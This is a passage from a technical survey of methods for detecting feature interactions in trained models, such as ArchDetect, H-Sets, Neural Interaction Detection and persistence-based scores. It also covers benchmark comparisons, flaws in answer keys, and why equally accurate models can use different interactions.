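ArchDetect computes ω twice, first with all other features at their input values and then with all of them at the baseline, and averages the results. With a zero baseline, (1,2) has a contrast of 2 in both contexts and a score of 4. The contrast for (3,4) is 4 when x₅ = 1 and 1 when x₅ = 0, so its score is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. The pairs (3,5) and (4,5) each score (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, so (1,2) ranks last. With a baseline of −1, the scores for the four pairs, in the same order, are 4, 10, 9 and 9, which equal the mean squared derivatives over the data.

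A complete average would cover every mixture of input and baseline values for the other features, and the number of mixtures doubles with each added feature. Tsang and colleagues justify using only two by assuming that no interaction among more than three features requires such a mixture. This is reasonable for text, where the baseline is a blank token that should not combine with real words in any special way. The assumption is riskier for tabular data, where the baseline may be an ordinary age or region. Suppose a model with four binary features contains the term x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄). With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, features 1 and 2 interact only when x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. ArchDetect does not check that context, so it scores the pair zero.

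The squared score has no sign, and because it divides by distance, it depends on the units of the features, as a derivative does. Enouen and Liu average ArchDetect scores over a validation set to get a global ranking. For the worked example with a zero baseline, this gives 5.5 for (3,4), 4.5 for (3,5) and (4,5), and 4 for (1,2).

Tsang and colleagues use the scores only to find interactions. They merge overlapping pairs into groups, here {1,2} and {3,4,5}, and measure each group's contribution as the change in output when its features change from their baseline values to their input values and all other features stay at the baseline. The contributions are 12 and 4. The 12 is the first group's whole effect, including the main effect of feature 1, and the interaction accounts for only 2 of it.

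The difference matters for the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which both teams analysed. Integrated Hessians gives pairs of negative adjectives positive scores. Janizek and colleagues explain this as saturation, since each additional negative adjective lowers the sentiment less than it would alone. Tsang and colleagues object that a pair such as "bad" and "awful" should have a negative score because it makes the review more negative. Both descriptions are correct, but only saturation is a form of non-additivity, which is what an interaction detector should measure.

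### Hessian-guided groups of pixels

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates finding interactions from measuring contributions, but for images. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the method starts from an influential pixel and adds pixels whose mixed derivative with it exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. If the set is still below its size limit, the search continues from the most strongly interacting pixel. The method replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation other than SoftPlus, because SoftPlus gave noisy interaction patterns.

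Mehrotra and colleagues score the importance of each set by integrating first derivatives along a path, because the Hessian can understate interactions where the network's output is flat. Flat regions still affect detection, since a pair whose mixed derivative is zero at the input never enters a set. They define the threshold on the signed derivative, so strong negative interactions do not qualify either. They also state that an interaction makes the expected mixed derivative positive. For smooth functions, this is true of the expected squared derivative, but the expected signed derivative for (3,5) in the worked example is zero.

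The main tests of H-Sets evaluate the final heat map of important pixels. One measure is how much replacing the highest-ranked pixels lowers the classifier's accuracy. H-Sets had the highest score on this measure for all four networks on both image datasets. But the score hardly depended on the Hessian threshold. For one network on ImageNet, it stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. The starting pixel could matter more. For another network, on bird photographs, random starting pixels lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.50. The method may well produce good heat maps, but these results are weak evidence that the size of a mixed derivative measures the strength of an interaction.

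## Scores read from network weights

A ReLU network's weights determine its creases, so an analyst can look for interactions in the weights instead of differentiating the output. *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced one such method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID). Once the network is trained, NID needs no baseline, reference distribution or data. But its score depends on how the network computes its function, so two networks with identical predictions can get very different scores.

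### From shared hidden units to a score

A feedforward network passes the features through layers of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.

Two features can interact only if both feed into some common hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. If no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, then each unit in the last hidden layer depends on at most one of them. The output is then a function that does not depend on x₁ plus a function that does not depend on x₂, which is the definition of no interaction.

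In most trained networks nearly every weight is nonzero, so this rule alone would allow every pair to interact. NID therefore measures strength, and to keep the search fast it looks only at units in the first hidden layer:

1. Compute each unit's influence z by multiplying the matrices of absolute weights in all later layers. This adds up, over every path from the unit to the output, the product of the absolute weights along the path.
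2. For each unit s and pair (i,j), take the smaller of the two absolute incoming weights and multiply it by the unit's influence.
3. Add the results over all units:

ω(i,j) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|Wₛᵢ|, |Wₛⱼ|).

Tsang and colleagues prove that z is an upper limit on how fast the output changes with the unit's value, if the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. The true rate can be much lower, because paths with opposite signs cancel in the output but add up in z.

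"Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights" compares six ways of averaging the absolute weights from the features into a hidden unit, using ten known functions. NID uses the minimum, which ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one. The paper also approximates the single unit ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂) by a quadratic function for features between −1 and 1. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is the smaller of |α₁| and |α₂| times a factor between 0.6 and 0.75, so the minimum tracks the interaction well.

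That calculation assumes a bias of zero. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) is linear over the same range, so it creates no interaction. NID still gives it the same score as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) because the formula doesn't include biases.

For larger groups, NID sorts each unit's incoming weights and considers only the top two features, the top three and so on. For a unit with weights 5, 3 and 1 on three features, the candidates are the first two as a pair and all three as a triple. This avoids testing every possible group, but Tsang and colleagues report that NID often classifies x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as a three-way interaction, although it contains only pairwise ones. One possible reason is that the sum equals ½[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²], so a network can compute it with units that each combine all three features.

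### One function, many scores

A small network can compute the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, exactly for features equal to −1 or +1. Let s = x₃ + x₄ + x₅. Then

f = 3 + 8x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + 3x₅ + 4ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2ReLU(x₃ + x₄) − 6ReLU(s + 1) + 6ReLU(s − 1).

The single-feature terms go straight to the output, so only the four ReLU units contribute to the interaction scores. NID scores (3,4) at 2 + 6 + 6 = 14, (3,5) and (4,5) at 12, and (1,2) at 4. The two units that take s as input have opposite signs and largely offset each other, but NID adds their strengths.

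Now change only the part of the network that computes 4ReLU(x₁ + x₂):

| Replacement for 4ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Where the predictions stay the same | NID score of (1,2) | Rank among the four interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | Last |
| 4ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 10ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 10ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Everywhere | 24 | First |
| 16ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | At every allowed input | 16 | First |
| 4ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 2) | Wherever both features are at least −1 | 0 | Last |

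The second row adds two identical units whose output weights are +10 and −10. Adding such units with output weights +c and −c changes no prediction but raises the feature pair's score by 2c. An analyst could therefore move any pair to the top of the ranking by choosing a large enough c. In the last row, the two features are first combined in the second layer, which NID leaves out, so a real interaction scores zero.

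NID can also find an interaction in an additive function. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) both equal x₁ + x₂ when both features are non-negative, as they are after the common step of rescaling data to between 0 and 1. Yet NID gives the first expression an interaction score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

Janizek and colleagues state the general objection that NID violates implementation invariance, the axiom that two models computing the same function should receive the same scores. Detectors that use only a model's outputs or derivatives satisfy this axiom by construction, as long as their settings are the same. NID does satisfy a narrower condition, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the function nor the score.

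### Why trained networks are better behaved

These constructions show what is possible, but trained weights are not a random sample of all the weights that compute a function. How well NID detects interactions in known functions depends on how the network was trained, and three features of training seem to matter.

The first is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty. Tsang and colleagues add the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. This discourages cancelling units. The pair in the second row of the table adds 24 to the sum of absolute weights without improving accuracy, so training with the penalty would tend to shrink its weights. The unit in the third row also incurs a larger penalty than the original, because its absolute weights total 18 instead of 6.

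Tsang and colleagues compared L1 with five other penalties, including L2, which uses squared weights. All six performed almost equally well, with average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95 over the ten functions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The comparison did not include a network without a penalty, so it does not show how much NID depends on having one.

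A penalty on absolute weights does not help with additive functions of non-negative features. For such features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) are equal, but the absolute weights total 3 in the first and 4 in the second. The penalty is therefore lower for the shared unit, which produces the false interaction, and rescaling the units does not change this.

This is a good reason for the second ingredient, a separate path for main effects. In one version of their network, Tsang and colleagues include a small unpenalised network for each feature and add its output to the main network's, so main effects can bypass the penalised units that NID reads. In their tests on two functions with strong main effects, the separate paths raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 on one and from 0.85 to 0.996 on the other.

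On a third function, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), and the single-feature networks learned a parabola for each of the three features, which left little for the main network to represent. Tsang and colleagues call these main effects spurious. But under the functional ANOVA definition, much of this term consists of main effects, and the remaining interaction is weaker than one would expect from the formula. Averaged over all ten functions, the AUC was 0.92 with or without the single-feature networks.

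The third ingredient is the assumption that training rarely produces units whose interactions cancel. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and give the example ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, where u is a weighted sum of two features. Together the two units compute an additive function, but the pair of features still gets a positive score. They consider exact cancellation "highly unlikely in practice" because of random fluctuations in the weights, but they do not test this.

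Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation can also distort NID's ranking. Two identical units with output weights 5 and −4.9 contribute almost nothing to the prediction, but they add 9.9 times the smaller incoming weight to the score. The worked example shows that offsetting units can be a sensible way to compute a function. A direct test would compare each pair's NID score with its interaction contrast in the same trained network.

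### Later measures based on weights

Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) found some support for NID's focus on the first layer in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*. They trained networks with four hidden layers on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and counted the units that mixed the two pairs. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the first layer largely kept the pairs separate, but nearly all second-layer units that carried either interaction mixed it with the other. Scoring the second layer in the same way would therefore produce false interactions such as (1,3). The experiment used one simple function, so it does not show how often features in more complicated models are first combined in a later layer.

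NIT addresses this by changing the network. It has a shared first layer followed by separate blocks, and a penalty limits the number of features each block can use. The output is the sum of the blocks, so two features that share no block cannot interact in the function the network computes. A low NID score does not guarantee this. Features that share a block may or may not interact, so an analyst still has to examine the block's output.

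The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on some data. For California house prices, a network with blocks of at most two features had a root-mean-square error of 0.448, against 0.445 for an ordinary network. For hourly bicycle rentals, the error was 0.31 with two features per block and 0.24 with four, against 0.22 for the ordinary network.

In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2020) kept the ordinary network but redefined interaction strength. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), uses ideas from persistent homology, a branch of topology that tracks how long a structure persists as a threshold changes. PID divides every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, then adds connections from strongest to weakest. A group of features is "born" at a unit when connections link all of its members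 to the unit and the unit to the output. It "dies" when another feature joins. The group's strength at that unit is the difference between the thresholds at birth and death, and PID combines the strengths from all units.

For example, a network might have one hidden unit, with incoming weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 from features 1, 2 and 3, and an output weight of 1. The group {1,2} has a birth value of 0.6 and a death value of 0.2, so its strength is 0.4. The pair's NID score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

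Doubling the incoming weights and the bias while halving the output weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and the NID score is still 0.6. For PID, the largest weight is now 1.6, so the link to the output appears only at 0.5/1.6 = 0.31, and feature 3 joins at 0.25. The group's strength falls from 0.4 to 0.06. PID therefore lacks invariance to this rescaling, the only kind of invariance that NID has.

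Liu and colleagues prove a different property they call local stability. If no normalised weight changes by more than δ, the strength of any group detected both before and after the change changes by at most a constant times δ. This bound is useful when someone trains the same network for another epoch and wants similar scores. It does not cover the rescaling above, which changes the weights a great deal without changing the function.

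PID follows connections through the whole network, whereas NID reduces the later layers to one influence per unit. In their main experiments, however, Liu and colleagues formed groups at first-layer units, as NID does, so PID would miss an interaction that first arises in the second layer. PID was only slightly more accurate than NID on the same ten functions. Liu and colleagues found that both methods were sensitive to the strength of the penalty but not to the network's architecture.

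*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea of shared units to the features learned by a crosscoder, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of those features. For each neuron and data point, the metric finds the feature with the largest contribution and treats the contributions of the others as the source of interaction. With two features, that is the smaller contribution, which is similar to NID's minimum but also depends on how active the features are. The derivation replaces ReLU(x) with its upper bound |x|, so a neuron that only adds two features can still appear to make them interact.

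### Objections from gradient-based methods

NID applies only to fully connected feedforward networks. Janizek and colleagues list convolutions, recurrent units and self-attention as cases it cannot handle. In self-attention, the network calculates from the input how strongly to combine different positions, so no fixed incoming weight measures how strongly two words are connected. Integrated Hessians can explain any network that can be differentiated twice. Liu and colleagues extended PID to convolutional networks for individual images, but described that experiment as exploratory.

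*Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* objects that NID's scores combine errors in the model with errors in reading interactions from it, so training a better network may not improve them. For their Hessian-based score, Cui, Marttinen and Kaski prove that, under certain conditions, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the prediction error. NID can have no such guarantee, because two networks with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different scores. Cui et al. also note that NID gives no measure of uncertainty.

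NID needs no smoothing on ReLU networks, which is an advantage over Hessian-based scores, but ArchDetect does not need it either. When Tsang and colleagues introduced ArchDetect in 2020, they listed dependence on a particular type of model among the problems with existing methods for attributing predictions to interactions.

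## How far detectors diverge when compared on known functions

The detectors described so far give the following scores to two pairs in the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅. Score sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Detector | What it describes | (1,2) | (3,4) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | Whole model | 4 | 1 | (1,2) |
| H² | Whole model | 0.04 | 1 | (3,4) |
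| Shapley interaction index, mean absolute value | Whole model | 2 | 1.5 | (1,2) |
| Mean squared Hessian | Whole model | 4 | 10 | (3,4) |
| Neural Interaction Detection (NID), hand-built network | Whole model | 4 | 14 | (3,4) |
| Pure coefficient | One prediction | 2 | 1 | (1,2) |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | One prediction | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Shapley interaction index; Faith-Shap, order 2 | One prediction | 2 | 2.5 | (3,4) |
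| Hessian at the input | One prediction | 2 | 4 | (3,4) |
| Integrated Hessians, zero baseline | One prediction | 1 | 1.17 | (3,4) |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians, zero baseline | One prediction | 2 | 1.67 | (1,2) |
| ArchDetect, zero baseline | One prediction | 4 | 8.5 | (3,4) |

Seven of the twelve rows rank (3,4) first, four rank (1,2) first, and one ties them. These scores contain no error, so the differences come entirely from what the detectors measure. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the scores, and the model they examine only approximates the function that generated the data. To test detectors under these conditions, researchers generate data from functions with known interactions, train models on the data and check which pairs each detector ranks highest.

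### Twelve functions in 2026

Gao and Sun ran the broadest of these comparisons. It covers the twelve functions on which H² did poorly, as described earlier. Ten of them, labelled F1 to F10, come from the tests that introduced NID. The other detectors had the following results:

| Detector | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
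| Interaction energy | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Not named | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Not named | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Not named | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Not named | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Iterative random forests | Not named | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The two XGBoost rows share trained models, as do the three neural-network rows, so differences between detectors within either group cannot come from the model. The last five rows use reference implementations, and the table does not list their models, so the 0.56 for Faith-Shap and the 0.87 for TreeSHAP may come from different models.

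Integrated Hessians and NID differed most clearly, with recalls of 0.94 and 0.67 on the same networks. NID uses only the weights, and a large weight need not mean a large interaction in the output. Its developers had reported average AUCs between 0.92 and 0.95 on F1 to F10, which is compatible with a recall of 0.67. With ten true pairs among 435, an AUC of 0.95 means that an average true pair ranks below 5% of the 425 false ones, or about 21 pairs, which is enough to push it out of the top 15.

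TreeSHAP and interaction energy measure different things, but their recall on XGBoost is almost the same, with interaction energy ahead by 0.01. The choice of model matters more here than the choice between these two detectors, since interaction energy's recall is 0.07 higher on the neural network than on XGBoost.

The reference implementation of TreeSHAP-IQ computes Shapley interactions exactly for tree models, while that of SHAP-IQ approximates them for any model. If the models were similar, the difference between 0.87 and 0.72 could therefore reflect sampling error. Faith-Shap's low result is also unlikely to come mainly from its definition, because at order 2 it divides three-way and four-way terms almost exactly as the Shapley interaction index does. Such small differences would rarely move a true pair below a false one.

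Even within this table, the ranking of detectors depends on the measure. Archipelago, the package that contains ArchDetect, scores higher than SHAP-IQ on Recall@15 but lower on average precision. It places more true pairs in the top 15 but ranks more false pairs ahead of true ones.

### Four functions in 2020

An older test gave nearly the opposite result for Archipelago. When Tsang and colleagues introduced ArchDetect, they tested it on four functions of 40 features, where each feature was either −1 or +1. The input to explain had every feature at +1, and the baseline had every feature at −1. Two-way ANOVA in the table is the classical test for interactions between two factors. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

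| Function | ArchDetect | Two-way ANOVA | NID | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of pairs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two 20-feature conditions, all at +1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two 20-feature conditions, one at −1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A 3-feature and a 20-feature condition | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

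Integrated Hessians scored 1.0 on the first function but did not apply to the others, which jump between two values and so have no useful derivatives.

All the detectors did well on products of pairs of features. The other functions contain terms that equal 1 when a whole group of features has specified values, and −1 otherwise. If a term requires 20 features to be +1, any two of them interact only when the other 18 are +1. ArchDetect finds the interaction because it always checks the context in which all other features have their input values. In data drawn at random, only about one row in a million meets all 20 conditions, so the term would leave almost no trace in an ANOVA or in a network trained on such data.

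Tsang and colleagues say the other detectors failed because they were not designed for these contexts. Sampling error better explains the failure of the Shapley indices. Meeting all 20 conditions raises the term by 2, so its pure interaction coefficient is 2. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair in the group 1/19 of that coefficient, or 0.105, and Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 0.0105. Pairs that share no term get exactly zero. On the second function, exact calculation would therefore rank every true pair above every false one, giving both indices an AUC of 1.0. But 40 features have about a trillion coalitions, so in practice the indices have to be estimated from a sample, which can easily miss the few coalitions that matter.

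The last row of the table supports this reading. Its function has 193 true pairs, three from the 3-feature condition and 190 from the 20-feature one. A detector that found the three easy pairs and guessed the rest would have an AUC of 0.508, which rounds to the 0.51 that both Shapley indices scored.

The functions also leave out interactions that appear only in a mixed context, which ArchDetect handles poorly. Tsang and colleagues describe the functions as suited to the contexts that ArchDetect checks.

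They also tested the choice of contexts on trained text and image models, by comparing the top pairs before and after adding each context. Using both contexts instead of the input context alone changed the list considerably, and adding random contexts after that changed it much less. This supports using both, but the later stability is partly automatic, because each new context has a smaller weight in the average than the one before.

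ArchDetect's lead in 2020 and its middling result in 2026 are therefore consistent. On the 2020 functions, a detector does well if it checks one particular context, and averaging over many contexts loses the signal. When interactions are present in most contexts, averaging loses little of the signal, and checking only two contexts for each input is less of an advantage.

### What counts as a true pair

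The answer keys should be checked as carefully as the detectors. The key for F1 to F10 lists 104 pairs as true, but 40 of them have an interaction strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, nearly all because the key splits higher-order terms into pairs. A single term with five features adds ten pairs to the key.

Two of the 40 pairs do not interact over the range of the inputs. For example, |u + v| contains an interaction if u and v can have opposite signs, but it equals u + v when neither can be negative. A detector that correctly ranks such a pair low is scored as wrong under the key.

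The weak pairs are concentrated in a few functions. Gao and Sun also have a method that returns a list of pairs instead of a ranking. With a neural network, it returned every pair above the 2% mark and none below it, so the lengths of its lists show where the weak pairs are:

| Function | Pairs listed as true | Pairs above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 | 11 each | 7 each |
| F3 | 9 | 9 |
| F4 | 10 | 10 |
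| F5 | 8 | 7 |
| F6 | 8 | 2 |
| F7 | 14 | 3 |
| F8 | 12 | 9 |
| F9 | 15 | 4 |
| F10 | 6 | 6 |

F6, F7 and F9 contain 28 of the 40 weak pairs. An average over the ten functions therefore mixes functions that mostly test whether a detector can find clear interactions with functions that mostly test whether it can find very faint ones. Dropping the weak pairs from the answer key can change a result a great deal. With XGBoost, it raises the share of true pairs that appear on Gao and Sun's lists from 62% to 91%, even though the lists stay the same.

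The 2% threshold is a judgement too, and it suits Gao and Sun's method well because it is that method's default. They also checked a 1% threshold, at which their method found 76–81% of the remaining pairs and its main competitor, DIAMOND, found 38%. Changing the threshold changes the percentages, but the gap between the methods remains.

The definition of interaction used here does not depend on strength, so weak pairs still count as interactions. But a pair that barely affects the output counts as much toward recall as one that dominates it.

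Recall also ignores the order of the true pairs, so two detectors can do equally well on a benchmark and still disagree about which interactions are strongest. In the worked example, the Shapley interaction index and the Hessian at the input both give nonzero scores to the four interacting pairs and zero to the other six. Both would get a perfect score on any of these benchmarks, but the Shapley interaction index ranks (1,2) second of the four and the Hessian ranks it last.

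### Using the model's own interactions as the key

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) test detectors against an answer key that includes the strength of each interaction. For each pair of features in a trained network, they calculate a target strength, which is the root mean square of the pair's functional ANOVA component. They then compare each detector's ranking of the pairs with the ranking by target strength. Because the key describes the network itself, the network's mistakes about the data do not count against the detectors.

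Their own detector, also called ORACLE, divides each feature's range into bins, then fits tables of main effects and pairwise interactions to the network's predictions by least squares. They report that ORACLE recovers the targets more accurately than sampling-based Shapley-type methods on synthetic and tabular regression data. They expect it to be less useful for features extracted from images and text, where bins have no natural meaning.

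This test is weak because its answer key contains exactly the quantity that ORACLE estimates. In the worked example, the target strengths of (1,2) and (3,4) are 2 and 1. A mean squared Hessian would rank (3,4) above (1,2) and score lower, even if computed perfectly. The test can show that ORACLE estimates its target well, but not that the target is the right one.

Correlated features cause a further problem because Kim and colleagues define the target with conditional averages. Under that definition, as shown earlier, even x₁ + x₂ contains an interaction when x₁ and x₂ are correlated. ORACLE's least-squares fit would find almost no interaction, so its result would not match the target.

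### Separating the detector's errors from the model's

A more informative design runs the same detectors on the true function and on models trained to imitate it. *How do features act in an individual prediction* does this for eight simple functions of eight features, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ and 10x₁x₂x₃. The results average over the seven non-additive functions, with five seeds and 20 predictions each. Precision@k is the share of true pairs among the top k, where k is the number of true pairs. The paper proposes case-based feature importance (CBFI), which scores a pair by an interaction contrast with all other features at their input values, averaged over many reference rows.

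| Detector | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| CBFI | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

When applied to the true function, the detectors are nearly perfect and give every non-interacting pair a score of exactly zero. When applied to the trained models, they miss some interacting pairs and give non-interacting pairs scores of up to 2–5% of the output's standard deviation. Accuracy drops partly because the models learned some interactions by mistake, and partly because of sampling error, which matters only once non-interacting pairs no longer score exactly zero. The paper reports that its own method is slightly less accurate than the established ones.

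Averaging the scores over predictions removes most of these errors. All three detectors in the table then rank the true pairs first for every function and model. H² also ranks them first on the true functions and the random forest, but its precision falls to 0.54 for XGBoost and 0.15 for the neural network. A detector that ranks pairs correctly on the true function can therefore still fail on a trained model.

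The benchmark also isolates sampling error by repeating each explanation ten times with different reference rows while keeping the model and prediction the same. This test uses one function and a random forest. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings order items the same way, averages 0.77 between repeats for n-Shapley values and 0.86 for CBFI. Without ties, a τ of 0.77 means that about 11% of comparisons between two feature pairs reverse order from one repeat to another. Many of these reversals probably involve pairs that do not interact, since only two of the 28 pairs do. Still, an analyst should not expect two different detectors to agree more closely than repeated runs of one detector.

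Errors in the model can be large even when its predictions are excellent. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, apply one detector to several networks trained on the same function:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

In one known function, only features 1 and 2 interact, and five other features are irrelevant. The detector averages the absolute interaction contrast over pairs of inputs and reference points. The true pair accounts for 31.0% of the total interaction strength in an ordinary neural network and 60.7% in a network built from units that multiply their inputs.

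The ordinary network's typical prediction error is 0.17, while y has a standard deviation of 4.9, so the network leaves only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained. Yet 69% of its measured interaction strength lies on pairs that do not interact in the function. That 69% is spread over 44 pairs, an average of 1.6% each, so the true pair probably still ranks first by a wide margin. The ranking is much more trustworthy here than any estimate of a particular pair's share of the model's interaction strength.

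More data and a better model can reduce the model's errors, and more computation can reduce sampling error, but neither affects disagreements over the definition of an interaction, such as the one in the opening table. Benchmarks based on recall or precision mostly measure model error and sampling error, because changing the definition usually reorders the true pairs without moving them below the false ones. The main exceptions are interactions that cancel when averaged, such as (3,5) in the worked example, and scores that divide by something close to zero, as H² does.

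### How closely do the detectors agree with one another?

The benchmark results above compare each detector with the known interactions and do not include rank correlations between different detectors' lists of pairs. The Kendall's τ values come from repeated runs of the same detector. However, if two detectors both have high recall, they agree to some extent, because their lists must share many of the true pairs.

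On Gao and Sun's neural networks, Integrated Hessians places 94% of the true pairs in its top 15, and NID places 67%. The two lists therefore share at most 67% of the true pairs, and at least 61% even if the detectors miss entirely different ones. For interaction energy and TreeSHAP on XGBoost, the range is 75% to 87%, so two detectors with almost the same recall could differ on up to a quarter of the true pairs. These ranges do not account for the false pairs on each list or the order of the true ones.

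A single rank correlation is also not enough to show how far two detectors diverge, because it depends on which pairs are included. In the worked example, the Spearman correlation between the Shapley interaction index and the Hessian at the input is 0.33 over the four pairs that interact, but 0.95 over all ten, because both detectors assign zero to the other six.

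## How equally accurate models come to use different interactions

Training minimizes loss, and models with quite different interactions can have nearly the same loss. This section compares different models using the same detector, interaction energy. For a product of ±1 features, interaction energy is the square of the product's coefficient.

### How far a coefficient can move

Write a model as a sum of terms, g(x) = Σ bⱼφⱼ(x), where each term has mean square 1 and the product of any two terms averages to zero. The products of ±1 features in the worked example are like this. Suppose the loss is squared error and the best model has coefficients βⱼ. Its errors are uncorrelated with every term, so the expected loss of g exceeds that of the best model by

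Σ (bⱼ − βⱼ)².

Moving one coefficient by d therefore raises the loss by d². If we accept a loss increase of up to ε, the coefficient can lie anywhere in β ± √ε. With ε = 0.05, √ε is about 0.22, so an interaction with a true coefficient of 0.2 can vanish or double, and a pair of features that does not interact can get a coefficient as large as 0.22.

Even a small tolerance allows a fairly large change, because a coefficient can move by the square root of the tolerance. If the outputs have variance 1, a tolerance of 1% of that variance lets a coefficient move by 0.1, a tenth of the outputs' standard deviation. An interaction at the 2% threshold that Gao and Sun use can disappear with a loss of only 0.04% of the variance. Large main effects change much less in proportion to their size. At ε = 0.05, a coefficient of 10 can change by only about 2%.

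The squared changes to all the coefficients must sum to less than ε, so changing one coefficient leaves less room to change the others. If two pairs each have a coefficient of 0.2, removing one adds 0.04 to the sum and removing both adds 0.08, so at ε = 0.05 a model can drop either pair but not both. With 50 features, a model that changed the coefficients of all 1,225 pairs by the same amount could change each by only about 0.006. Each coefficient's range is correct on its own, but no single model can be at the end of every range.

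Changing the ranking of interactions adds less error than removing one. In the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, removing 2x₁x₂ adds 4 to the mean squared error. Setting the coefficients of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ both to 1.5 adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or 0.4% of the variance of f. With any tolerance above 0.5, some of the accepted models have more interaction energy in (3,4) than in (1,2).

These ranges are centred on the best model. If the reference model is worse than the best by δ, the half-width grows to √(ε + δ). Other smooth losses, such as log loss, also increase roughly quadratically near the best model, so the square-root rule holds approximately for them.

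### Curved main effects in place of an interaction

Dependent features widen the ranges, because other terms can make up for a changed coefficient. Let v be the part of a term's variance that the other terms cannot reproduce. If the other coefficients adjust, changing this term's coefficient by d raises the loss by only vd², so its range becomes β ± √(ε/v).

For the product of two correlated features, v can be tiny even when the other terms are all main effects. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal with correlation ρ, and look for the best additive approximation to x₁x₂. By symmetry, try

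A = ρ + a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1).

The error of the best approximation must average to zero at every value of x₁. Given x₁, the mean of x₁x₂ is ρx₁², and the mean of x₂² − 1 is ρ²(x₁² − 1). Matching the two sides gives a = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and the same value works for x₂. The variance of x₁x₂ is 1 + ρ² and that of A is 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²), which leaves an error of

(1 + ρ²) − 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

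| ρ | Variance of x₁x₂ | Error without an interaction | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 1.1% |

The reason is the identity x₁x₂ = ½[x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)²]. When the features move together, the last square is nearly zero, so the product is close to ½x₁² + ½x₂², a sum of separate curves in each feature. At ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the half-width √(ε/v) is about 1.6, so if the true interaction coefficient is 1, an equally accurate model could have a coefficient anywhere from −0.6 to 2.6. Yet the partial-dependence surface of x₁x₂ has an interaction energy of 1, while the surface of A has an interaction energy of 0.

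An interaction can also substitute for a nonlinear main effect. *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (Matuschek and Kliegl, 2015) simulates 5,000 responses that depend only on x², and a second feature z whose correlation with x is about 0.7. It then fits a model with straight-line main effects and the product xz. The product gets a coefficient of 0.96 and a t-value of 15, although z has no effect on the response.

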